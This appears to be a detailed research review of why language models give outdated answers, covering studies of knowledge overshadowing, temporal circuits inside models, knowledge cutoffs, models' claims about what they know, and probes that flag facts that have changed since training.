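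Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found even larger effects of wording. They gave 31 open-weight models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models tended to answer from memory more often for countries that people write about more, but the pattern disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B. Replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate at which Qwen3 14B relied on memory by 95 points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a preference for memory or prompt is not a stable property of a model.

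Facts that change may follow a different pattern from stable ones. Jeripity Venkata, who tested mostly stable facts, found that popularity predicted resistance to the document, while the number of edits to the subject's entry in the Wikidata database did not. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicted resistance more consistently than its popularity did. If so, models may be hardest to correct on the facts for which a current document matters most.

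The three-regime account also fits the other experiments only in part. It correctly predicts that telling a model to follow an outdated text will make its answers worse. But it also suggests that models will nearly always follow a single document, whereas the neutral outdated texts overturned only about a third of correct medical answers, and the small Llama models mostly ignored the invented deprecations. Those deprecations may have been poor evidence because they were implausible, but that explanation could fit almost any result unless document quality is measured separately.

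Instructing a model to trust the document makes it more likely to adopt a current release note, but also an outdated one.

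## Why models fall back on a default answer

A document in the prompt competes with the answer the model would have given without it. That default answer comes from the training text, and the makeup of that text helps explain why stating a version or year often doesn't change the answer.

### Mixed text with few labels

A language model learns by predicting the next word in web pages, books and code. A forum post from 2016 uses `df.append(...)` and one from 2024 uses `pd.concat(...)`, but neither includes the pandas version. Similarly, training text contains many correct answers to the question of who is US president, from George Washington onwards (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026, *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*). How often each name appears affects which one the model gives.

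If a version number regularly appears next to one form of a call, the model can learn the connection. If such pairs are rare, its best prediction stays close to how common each form is overall. A toy estimate shows how this could work:

```
P(new form, given the new version) = (n + k × s) / (n + k)
```

Here n is the number of training examples that state the new version, all of which use the new form. The share of the new form in all text, labelled or not, is s. The constant k sets how many labelled examples it takes to match the weight of that overall share. Statisticians use formulas like this to combine a little specific evidence with a general expectation. Nobody has measured k for a language model, so the values k = 50 and s = 0.2 are only for illustration:

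| Labelled examples of the new form | Probability of the new form |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

With ten labelled examples, stating the version has some effect, but a model that always picks the likelier form still writes the old one. This resembles the medical tests, in which GPT-5 chose old guidelines more often when the question gave an earlier year, but still too rarely. It also fits the poor results on recent software releases, which have few labelled examples. If the new form spreads to half of all text, ten labelled examples are enough to give it a probability of 0.58. But that spread also makes a wrong answer more likely for someone who still uses the old version.

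The estimate doesn't account for a model's ability to generalise. Pandas 2.0 removed `append`, so 2.1 and 2.2 don't have it either. A model that learns this rule from one release note doesn't need separate examples for each release.

Simple counts do predict one kind of default, the year a model treats as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the fragment "In [year] there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is, in effect, the model's present. Across 13 base models, which are trained only to continue text, this year was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

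The training data of one of these models, OLMo 2, is public, so the researchers could count the verbs that follow such phrases in it. Developers trained the model on two collections in turn, and the counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first and 2024 for the second. The year implied by the 7-billion-parameter model's own verbs moved from 2022 to 2024.

van Adrichem and colleagues then put a different year in the system prompt. When asked for the current year, models gave the new one in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted years brought the tenses into line in just one of eight models. So a model can repeat a stated year correctly while its other predictions still follow the training data. That may be part of the reason why a date in the system prompt so often failed to bring out Vietnam's new provinces, although choosing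 a verb tense is a simpler task than choosing a fact.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A frequent pattern can also suppress a rarer one that the model has learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) called this *knowledge overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question contains several conditions, the model may answer as if one of them were missing. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because the words "machine learning" had outweighed "African".

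Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect. They used pairs of statements that share most of their words but differ in a short condition and in the answer. In the pandas case, the shared words could be "to add a row in pandas", the conditions 1.5 and 2.0, and the answers `append` and `concat`. If the first pairing is more common in the training data, the measure is:

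```
R = (how often the model says "append" for 2.0)
    / (how often it says "append" for 1.5)
```

R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer when asked about the rarer condition. R is 1 if the condition makes no difference, meaning the model is giving a pure default answer.

The researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens, the words or word pieces that a model processes. This gave them exact counts and ruled out false statements in the data. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

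- **Popularity.** The common pairing appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare one.
- **Length.** The whole prompt was up to 100 times as long as the condition.
- **Model size.** The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters.

Error rises with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much error as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, and the fitted lines predicted the models' error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%.

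This account differs from the toy estimate in one testable respect. In the toy estimate, 1,000 labelled examples of `concat` give a probability of 0.95 even if 100,000 other examples show `append`. The overshadowing law depends on the ratio between the two, so at 100:1 it predicts many errors regardless of the absolute numbers. Zhang and colleagues stress that more common knowledge can overshadow even knowledge that is not rare. If they are right, publishing more pages about pandas 2.0 will help less than expected while the old pages still outnumber them.

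The length effect matters for coding because a version number takes up only a few tokens in a prompt that may contain hundreds of lines. The main evidence for the effect comes from the synthetic data, and the only evidence from a commercial model is an anecdote. GPT-4o correctly put the chance of finding a dead cat alive in Schrödinger's box at 0%, but put it at 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

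The claim that larger models overshadow more is harder to reconcile with the tests of software versions, where the strongest models listed the fewest parameters from the wrong release. Those models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The straight-line trends must flatten eventually, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Zhang and colleagues used the effect to build a correction called contrastive decoding. The program computes the probabilities of the next word twice, with and without the condition, and picks the plausible word whose probability the condition raises most. With made-up numbers:

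| | `append` | `concat` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with "2.0" in the prompt | 60% | 30% |
| Probability without it | 80% | 10% |
| First divided by second | 0.75 | 3 |

Ordinary decoding would produce `append`, while the correction produces `concat`. On the time questions in the researchers' own test set, the correction raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% and Mistral 7B's from 39.5% to 61.2%. The correction adds no facts, so in those cases the right answer was already available to the model, which had given the default instead. A program using the method has to find the overshadowed words, which the researchers did by removing candidate words one at a time.

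### Tools for looking inside a model

The evidence so far comes from the text models produce and the probability of each word. Other researchers have used a few standard tools to examine the computation inside the models.

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Attention heads add information copied from other tokens, so "2020" at the start of a sentence can influence a word at the end. Blocks called MLPs transform the information at a single token and add the result. The model predicts the next word from the last token's numbers after the final layer.

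*Activation patching* tests what these numbers do. A researcher runs the model on a question such as "Who is the head of state of France?" and on the same question with a date, then copies the numbers for one token at one layer from the dated run into the undated run. If the answer changes, the copied numbers carried enough information to change it. That doesn't show that the layer stores the fact, because earlier layers may have produced the numbers.

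A *linear probe* reads a model's internal numbers without changing them. It computes a weighted sum of those numbers, using weights that researchers fit on labelled examples, for instance to separate questions that the model will get wrong from the rest. Researchers often report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

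### Conflicts between an old and a new fact

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* applies these tools to changes of office-holder. It defines a *parametric temporal conflict* as a case where the model gives the former holder's name a higher probability than the newer holder's when the question has no date, but a lower probability when the question begins with a date in the newer holder's term.

Hossain and colleagues collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which a post changed hands between 2010 and 2024. The posts were those of heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each former holder had served for at least 180 days, long enough for texts to mention them.

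A name can be more likely than one alternative and still be very unlikely, so the researchers added a *recovery filter*. The newer name had to average a probability of about 5% per token when the question included the date. They counted anything lower as missing knowledge. The threshold is lenient, since a three-token name can pass with a total probability of about one in 8,000.

| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts among them | Newer name after a date prefix | Answers changed by patching | AUROC of the probe |
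|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% | 0.60 |

The high recovery rates after a date prefix are weak evidence that most outdated answers are errors of selection, because the rates largely follow from how a conflict is defined. A record counts as a conflict only if one date cue, "As of 2022, who was ...", has already reversed the model's preference. The recovery test then puts a similar cue, "In 2022:", before the undated question, so it measures how often a second wording repeats the effect of the first. The second wording didn't repeat it in 19 to 39% of cases.

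The results for all 8,746 records are a better guide to how much a date helps. The fourth column follows from the others by subtraction:

| Model | Former holder preferred without a date | Date corrects the preference | Date makes a correct preference wrong | Newer holder preferred with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 47.6% |
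| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 50.5% |

The date corrected only 5 to 14% of the outdated preferences. In the smallest model, corrections barely outnumbered new errors, so many of its conflicts may be random switching between two names it learned only weakly. The filter removes about half of these conflicts. In Llama, corrections outnumbered new errors by more than two to one, which is harder to explain by chance.

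These figures don't show that missing knowledge explains the remaining outdated preferences, about nine in ten. A model may have learned the current holder's name and still favour the former holder's when given the date. But a model that had learned neither name would favour the former holder's about half the time, which is close to the observed 53 to 54%.

The patching result is also less informative than it looks. In Llama, the patch worked best in the last of the 32 layers, where the last token's numbers have nearly become the prediction of the next word, so copying them is close to copying the answer. Patches in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect in any model. This finding is more useful because it shows that information from the date reaches the last token only late in the computation.

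Hossain and colleagues also computed the average change that a date makes to the residual stream and added it to runs without a date. This brought out the newer name in 29 to 62% of the conflicts, compared with 18 to 31% for a random change of the same size. The particular change that a date makes therefore matters, but many of these preferences were weak enough for a random change to reverse.

When told to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, the models gave the newer name in only 15 to 42% of the conflicts, much less often than when they were given a date. The word "current" may help so little because old pages also use it for whoever held the office at the time.

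When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, the date prefix led them to give the newer name in 1 to 15% of the conflicts. Much of their output was useless as an answer, such as the statement that Sri Lanka's head of state is the president. All four are base models, which often continue a question in this way, so the result is weak evidence about assistants.

A probe that read the model's state on the undated question could not reliably predict whether a conflict was present. Its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66, close to chance, and at the main threshold it caught only 3 to 23% of the conflicts. An assistant therefore can't use this kind of probe to decide when to warn that its answer may be out of date.

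The conflicts also varied from model to model. Of the 1,287 records that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six caused one in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193, but the two Qwen models shared only 38, even though they have the same architecture and training data. Heads of state had the highest conflict rates, up to 23.5% in Llama. This could be because so much has been written about long-serving leaders, but Hossain and colleagues did not count how often each name appeared.

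### How a stated year selects an answer

When a model does use the year correctly, the information takes two paths through the network. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) follows these paths in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer is Real Madrid, but it becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020.

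They first blocked individual connections between tokens. Blocking the connection from the year to the tokens of Ronaldo's name lowered the probability of the right team, mostly in the early and middle layers. Blocking the connection from the year to the last token also lowered it, but from the middle layers onward. Blocking the connection from the year to the verb "played" made little difference.

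The year therefore affects the answer partly through the subject. As the model processes "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo", the year changes the representation of the name. When the researchers copied that representation into the 2020 prompt, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the probabilities of his other teams hardly changed. A general 2010 signal, computed from other people's names, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So the representation carries information specific to this person in that year, as well as the date.

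The rest of the question then determines which part of this representation the model uses. Replacing "played for" with another relation changed which attention heads read from the name. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads read changed the top prediction in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for randomly chosen heads.

In the other path, information passes directly from the year to the last token, and MLPs in the upper layers use it to favor one team. Copying only this signal from the 2010 prompt closed 37 to 49% of the gap between the two prompts, but at most 1% when the MLPs were held fixed.

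The effects of the two paths roughly add up. In three models, the sum of the separate effects came within 5% of the combined effect, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. The models used both paths for most questions, but the balance depended on the type of fact. The path through the subject accounted for 64 to 75% of the effect for political offices, but only 20 to 46% for sports teams.

Niwa and colleagues studied only questions that the model answered correctly, and only subjects for which it gave different correct answers for at least two years. Their account therefore describes how the model selects the right answer, but leaves open why it sometimes fails. Information about the year may not reach the model's representation of the subject, or the upper layers may not turn it into a preference for the right answer. Both paths may also work but be outweighed by a stronger association with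 the common answer. Because the effects add up, this last possibility would look much like overshadowing. Blocking the same connections in questions that the model gets wrong could help distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear how much word order matters. A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so the path through the subject works only if the year comes first. In "How do I add a row in pandas 2.0?", the version comes after the task, so the model processes "add a row" without it. If models handle code the way they handle facts about footballers, stating the version at the start might help, but Niwa and colleagues tested only prompts that began with the year. Word order also can't explain why a date in the system prompt helped less with the Vietnamese addresses than a date at the start of the question, since both come before the address.

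### Components that respond to time

An earlier study looked for individual attention heads that handle dates. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, removed parts of three models' computations and kept track of which ones the correct answer depended on. A few heads mattered for facts tied to a year but not for facts that never change, such as the number of sides of a triangle. The researchers call them *temporal heads*. Switching them off had these effects:

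| Model | Heads switched off | Probability of the right answer, dated facts | Probability of the right answer, unchanging facts | General quiz score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Without the heads, the models more often gave an answer from another year. For presidents of South Korea, the confusion was greatest around the changes of office in 2003 and 2008. The heads also responded, though less strongly, to descriptions such as the year of the Athens Olympics, so they don't only detect four-digit numbers. In one demonstration, adding a head's output from prompts with the right year changed the model's answer from the incorrect "Vladimir Putin" to "Dmitry Medvedev".

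These heads can't be the only place where the year has an effect. In Llama 2, removing them left 25.6 of the original 29.7 percentage points, which suggests that several paths carry the information.

Govindan and colleagues studied the MLPs instead. They used transcoders, which imitate an MLP with many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. This makes it easier to work out what each feature responds to. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 responded to years in general, others to one particular year, and a third group to content typical of a period, such as text about the coronavirus pandemic.

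To test the general features, the researchers inverted all 31 and asked questions that named a year. When asked about 2020, the model had favoured the answer for that year, but after the inversion it favoured the answer it gave when asked for the most recent case. This nearly recreates the fault on purpose, because the model answers more as if the year weren't in the prompt. However, other wrong answers also became more likely, so the answer score for 2020 dropped from 0.91 to 0.38, lower than the 0.51 for the model's own "most recent" answers. Inverting 31 random features lowered the score only to 0.74.

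The reverse was much harder. The researchers amplified about 40 features for a chosen year while the model answered questions that asked for the most recent case. For 2020, this raised the score from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the question named the year. For 2024, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the words "most recent" were still competing with the added signal.

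The features' roles are less distinct in other models. In Qwen3 4B, inverting the time features also lowered scores on arithmetic and common-sense questions, so those features do more than represent dates.

### Missing knowledge or wrong selection?

A cue that doesn't contain the answer, such as a date or a reminder, can help show whether a model lacks a fact or has it but selects the wrong answer. If the model answers correctly with the cue more often than it would by chance, it had the fact. If it doesn't, the fact may be missing or the cue may be too weak.

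| Case | What the tests found | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A governor who left office after the cutoff | The model could not have learned of the change | Missing knowledge |
| PyTorch functions that GPT-5 invented | The names exist in no tracked version | Missing knowledge |
| Vietnamese addresses | "As of" and a date raised six models to 100% | Wrong selection |
| Later events in answers "as of" a past date | The models gave the right answers without the cutoff | Wrong selection |
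| Office-holder conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B | A date corrected 7.3% of records and spoiled 2.8% | Wrong selection, for a small share |
| Old Medicaid limits | Nobody tested whether a cue brings out the new value | Unclear |

The Vietnamese addresses are the strongest case for wrong selection, because current assistants wrote their own answers and the date contained no information about the new provinces. The office-holder experiments add evidence from inside the network but cover a much smaller share of errors.

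Some errors fall between the two explanations, because a model can know both answers without knowing which condition each belongs to. It may have seen plenty of `append` and `concat` but very little text that connects the change to version 2.0. In the toy estimate, this is the case of a small n. The model's selection process is sound, but adding "2.0" to the prompt can't help much because the model associates little with that number. A release note in the prompt would supply the connection. The lack of gain from version labels in LibEvoBench fits this explanation as well as it fits a model that ignores the label. The same is true of the correct answers with wrong dates in the tests with Wikipedia facts.

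The experiments that examined models' internals used open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of their questions concerned people, offices and sports teams. Applying the results to software or law is an inference. It is supported by the fact that training text mixes versions and jurisdictions without labels, much as it mixes years. But years mean the same thing everywhere, so a model can learn one way of handling them and reuse it across millions of facts. Version 2.0 means different things for pandas and PyTorch, so a model can reuse less of what it learns about version numbers. Niwa and colleagues list places as an untested case.

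Researchers could test the inference on pandas with existing methods. They would ask a model which release removed `append`, have it write code for 1.5 and for 2.0, and keep the cases where it names the right release but writes the wrong call. Patching activations between the two coding prompts would show whether the version number reaches the point where the model chooses the function.

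## What models know about the age of their own knowledge

An outdated answer does less harm if the assistant warns the user that it may be out of date. To warn users when it should, an assistant needs to know roughly when its knowledge ends and which facts are likely to have changed since. A model can do one well and the other badly, and the cutoff it states may not reflect what it knows about either.

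### Stated and effective cutoffs

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure models' effective cutoffs instead of relying on the stated ones. The researchers tested how well each model predicted documents from different dates, since a model should do best on text from its own period. The effective cutoffs often differed from the stated ones. The reasons, as summarised in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), are that web crawls contain many old pages and developers' filters miss duplicates.

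Van Adrichem and colleagues compared Cheng and colleagues' method with their own verb-tense test on 13 base models. Its estimates of when the training data ended were off by 2.71 years on average, compared with 0.85 years for the verb-tense test. For OLMo 2 7B, whose data runs to December 2023, it gave a date of September 2018. Calling this an error is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to estimate the age of the text a model had absorbed, and most of that text can be older than the newest page.

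Models can also learn recent information but still give older information as the latest. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events and posts, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. Afterward, they gave the current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time.

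Pęzik and colleagues used news instead. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 draw about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They then checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, whose answers they judged unpredictable. The tested models could answer "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the scores suddenly dropped:

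| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Declined to answer after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 | 58% |
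| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop may mark the end of one phase of training. However, eleven models from nine developers have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that their training schedules all coincided. More plausible explanations are that the questions get harder from that point on, or that the developers share a gap in their web data. The last drop is better evidence because it varies more between models and usually falls within a few months of the developer's date.

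### What models say about their cutoff

Models often misstate their own cutoff by a year or more, and none in this table gives a date later than the developer's. gpt-oss-120b answers September 2021, which is almost three years too early. That was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, so gpt-oss-120b may be repeating a sentence that an older model wrote.

Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 for the current year in ten different ways. Before instruction training, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After it, all ten prompts produced 2023, the most common year in the instruction data. When the researchers repeated the training with 200 added to every year in that data, the model gave the current year as 2223. A model's answer about the current year therefore depends heavily on a small, late part of its training, and developers can change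 it without changing the model's knowledge of the world.

Training a model to respect a cutoff can hide some of its knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o denies knowing about any event after October 2023, in line with its stated cutoff, but warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. Refusals alone can't show whether a model lacks the later facts or has only learned to decline questions about them.

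### Knowing a value and claiming to know it

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both what models know and what they claim to know about the same facts. They were interested in financial backtests, in which a model "predicts" past prices, and which are worthless if the model already knows those prices. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, share prices of 50 companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

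Each model first picked the right value from a short list, with no mention of whether it knew the answer. In a separate prompt, every value appeared twice, roughly like this:

```
Recall US inflation in June 2023.
A. 3.0%. I know this value.
B. 3.0%. I do not know this value. This is my best guess.
C. 3.4%. I know this value.
D. 3.4%. I do not know this value. This is my best guess.
...
```

For the accuracy score, the researchers left out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. That left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%. They reported claims of knowledge for all 2,226 facts, so the headline comparison for GPT-5, 76% right against 38% claimed, uses two different sets. The fourth column below gives the approximate claim rate on the controlled facts, worked out from the paper's other figures:

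| Model | Right, controlled facts | Claimed to know, all facts | Claimed to know, controlled facts | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

On the same facts, GPT-5's gap is therefore about 31 points rather than 38, which is still large. Its denials of knowledge are even less informative than the last column suggests, because the 61% includes facts from after its knowledge ended, which it was right to disclaim. Among the facts it disclaimed, GPT-5 answered 75% of the older ones correctly, compared with 33% of the later ones.

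Some of these denials may be reasonable caution. The prompt offered no way to say "fairly sure", and someone who is 75% sure of a share price would probably not claim to know it. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right but claimed to know 5%. Recognising $55.51 in a list of four prices is also easier than recalling it. A user can trust GPT-5 when it claims to know one of these facts, but shouldn't assume it has no relevant knowledge when it says it doesn't know.

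Smaller models erred in the other direction, toward overconfidence. Two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters classed roughly 70% of the facts as known but got 36 to 37% right. All the models in the study are older than the current flagships, which may behave differently.

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge ended. They took the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance, and used a similar rule for its claims:

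| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Model's own answer | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

For GPT-5, all four dates nearly agree. Llama's knowledge of these facts faded ten quarters before its stated cutoff, but its responses still contained claims to know them for seven of those quarters.

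On the news questions, Llama's last drop comes in September 2023, more than two years later than in FinDendro. Both results could be right. Many outlets report a major news event, while few pages state the average yen exchange rate for a particular month, so a model may learn about the event but not the rate. FinDendro's mix of questions could also make Llama's knowledge seem to end earlier than it does. Federal Reserve decisions make up 25% of the facts before 2021 but only 6% afterwards, and Llama's scores suggest that they were much easier for it than the economic figures. Either way, a model's effective cutoff varies by subject, and the stated cutoff is usually closest to the effective one for the best-covered subjects.

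### Claims that follow the prompt

Giving a model a date in the prompt can make it claim to know an outcome less often, with little change in its accuracy. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each value, first without a date and then with an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. With the date, the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's rate fell from 63% to 0% with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, with its rate rising from 37% to 46%.

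When told that it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct figure, $55.51. The denial isn't necessarily dishonest, because the prompt told the model to answer as it would have on that date. But it shows that a prompt's wording can lead a model to claim ignorance of information it still has.

### Which facts may have changed

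Even an accurate cutoff doesn't tell the user which answers are out of date. A model from 2022 still has the right capital of France and may have the wrong coach for Paris Saint-Germain. Elbadry and colleagues looked for a signal that separates such cases in six open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and company owners, with the full list of past holders for each. They sorted the answers by whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff and by whom the model named. The main categories look like this for Llama 2:

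| Changed since the cutoff? | The model names | Their label | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The right holder | Stable-correct | Carney, Bank of England, 2014 | 279 |
| No | A holder from before the cutoff | Anachronism | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook, 2020 | 130 |
| Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Stale-recall | Tuchel, Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | 190 |
| Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Obsolete-current | Wolf, Pennsylvania, 2024 | 165 |
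| Yes | Nobody on the list | Confabulation | Bilić, NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | 864 |

When a fact had changed, about 70% of Llama 2's wrong answers were names that had never been correct, though some of these may have once been correct and were missing from the list of correct answers.

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a linear probe, which they call the *drift probe*, to predict from the model's activations at the start of its answer whether the fact had changed since the cutoff. They tested it on facts left out of its training and only on questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could rely largely on the year in the question. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. Ordinary measures of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words or how much its repeated answers disagree, averaged 0.49 to 0.54. Existing probes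 for truthfulness and uncertainty did little better, at 0.53 to 0.56.

The uncertainty measures fail partly because a model can produce an old name with very little uncertainty. About 31% of the stale-recall answers had less uncertainty than the typical correct answer. Sampling the model several times doesn't help either if it gives the same old name each time.

A second probe, the *provenance probe*, separated stale-recall answers from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Some models gave few stale-recall answers (Qwen 2.5 gave 18), so their scores are less certain. The probe detects only whether an answer matches a former holder. It can't identify the document or date the answer came from, which a user would need in order to check it.

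### Sensing a change that came after training

A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its cutoff, so the drift probe must be detecting something the model could learn beforehand. The obvious candidate is how often that kind of fact changes. For example, football clubs replace coaches far more often than companies change owners.

Elbadry and colleagues tested this explanation with a baseline that doesn't use the model at all:

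```
score = 1 − exp(−r × t)
```

Here r is the average number of times a year the post changed hands before the cutoff, and t is the number of years from the cutoff to the date in the question. If a post changed hands four times in 20 years, r is 0.2, and the score three years after the cutoff is 0.45. For a club that replaces its coach every two years, r is 0.5, and the score after the same three years is 0.78.

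| Facts | Drift probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Post had changed hands before the cutoff (92% of questions) | 0.905 | 0.709 |
| The same questions, averaged over the four kinds of post | 0.882 | 0.743 |
| No recorded change before the cutoff (8%) | 0.777 | 0.500 |

The baseline did better than every measure of uncertainty, so changeability is clearly a large part of what one needs to know. The probe did better still, including on posts with no earlier changes, and it doesn't depend entirely on recognising the kind of post. When the researchers trained it on 17 of the 18 kinds of fact in a larger set and tested it on the remaining one, its average AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.821.

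A probe could beat the baseline by making a better forecast from term limits, planned retirements and struggling teams, even if the model doesn't know about the change. The baseline uses a constant rate and ignores everything else that people write about a post. Pennsylvania limits its governors to two consecutive terms, and Tom Wolf's second was due to end in January 2023. A model with a cutoff of September 2022 could have read about that and about the election to replace him. The probe's scores also fit this explanation. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts that appeared most often near dates in a large public text collection, and 0.782 for the quarter that appeared least often.

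Elbadry and colleagues offer another experiment as evidence that the probe detects something specific to each model. They asked two models the same questions about posts that had changed hands between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of cases. But each model has its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, which makes this result less impressive. One comparison also used 985 questions, more than a 20% test set could supply, so some had probably appeared in the probes' training data.

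The signal could still be useful for deciding what to look up. In a simulation, a program could check 20% of the answers against a current database. Using the drift probe to select those answers caught 63% of the facts that had changed, compared with 49% for the baseline, 45% for uncertainty about the first word, and 20% for random selection. Overall accuracy rose to 76.5% with the probe, compared with 73.0% with uncertainty and 71.7% with random selection. The simulation assumed every lookup returned the right answer.

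Users of commercial assistants can't train such a probe because they have no access to the activations, and nothing in the study suggests that the models use the signal to qualify their own answers. A more practical method is to judge from the question alone whether its answer changes over time. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) presents a small classifier that does this for questions in several languages.

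### Versions and places

No published study appears to test whether models can estimate how reliable their knowledge of a particular software version or jurisdiction is. Cipollone et al. and Feng scored models' recalled answers but not their confidence in those answers. Elbadry et al. list software interfaces and legislation as future work.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their confidence before and after answering questions. Translating general questions from English into Marathi, an Indian language, had little effect on the quality of these ratings. But on 201 questions from Marathi news about local events, the ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The local subject matter thus seems to have caused more trouble than the language, though the questions concerned news, not rules.

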